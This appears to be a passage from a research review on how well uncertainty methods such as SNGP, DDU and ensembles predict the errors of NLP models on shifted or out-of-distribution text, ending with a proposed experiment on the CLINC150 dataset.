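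Evidence from shifted text is older and more limited. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (2022) measures how closely the entropy of predictions follows the loss for several models, including BERT with SNGP and BERT with DDU. In one comparison, SNGP had the highest correlation for individual tokens, but the paper warns that variation between training runs could explain the differences. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that SNGP with ELECTRA ranked errors poorly when labelling names in news text, so its value for labelling individual words is uncertain.

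*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) reports an earlier text experiment with a recurrent network, an older kind of text model. The network learned to classify posts from ten newsgroups, and the "shifted" posts came from ten others. Because the network had never learned those classes, the experiment tested near-OOD detection rather than gradual drift. Most methods gave the lowest confidence to completely different text and higher confidence to the shifted posts, and ensembles gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy.

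No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to examine whether SNGP's scores predict a pre-trained transformer's errors as its input text gradually degrades. CLINC150 would be suitable for such a test. A researcher could add typing or transcription errors to the supported requests at several rates, then compute accuracy, ECE and the AUROC for predicting the model's errors at each rate.
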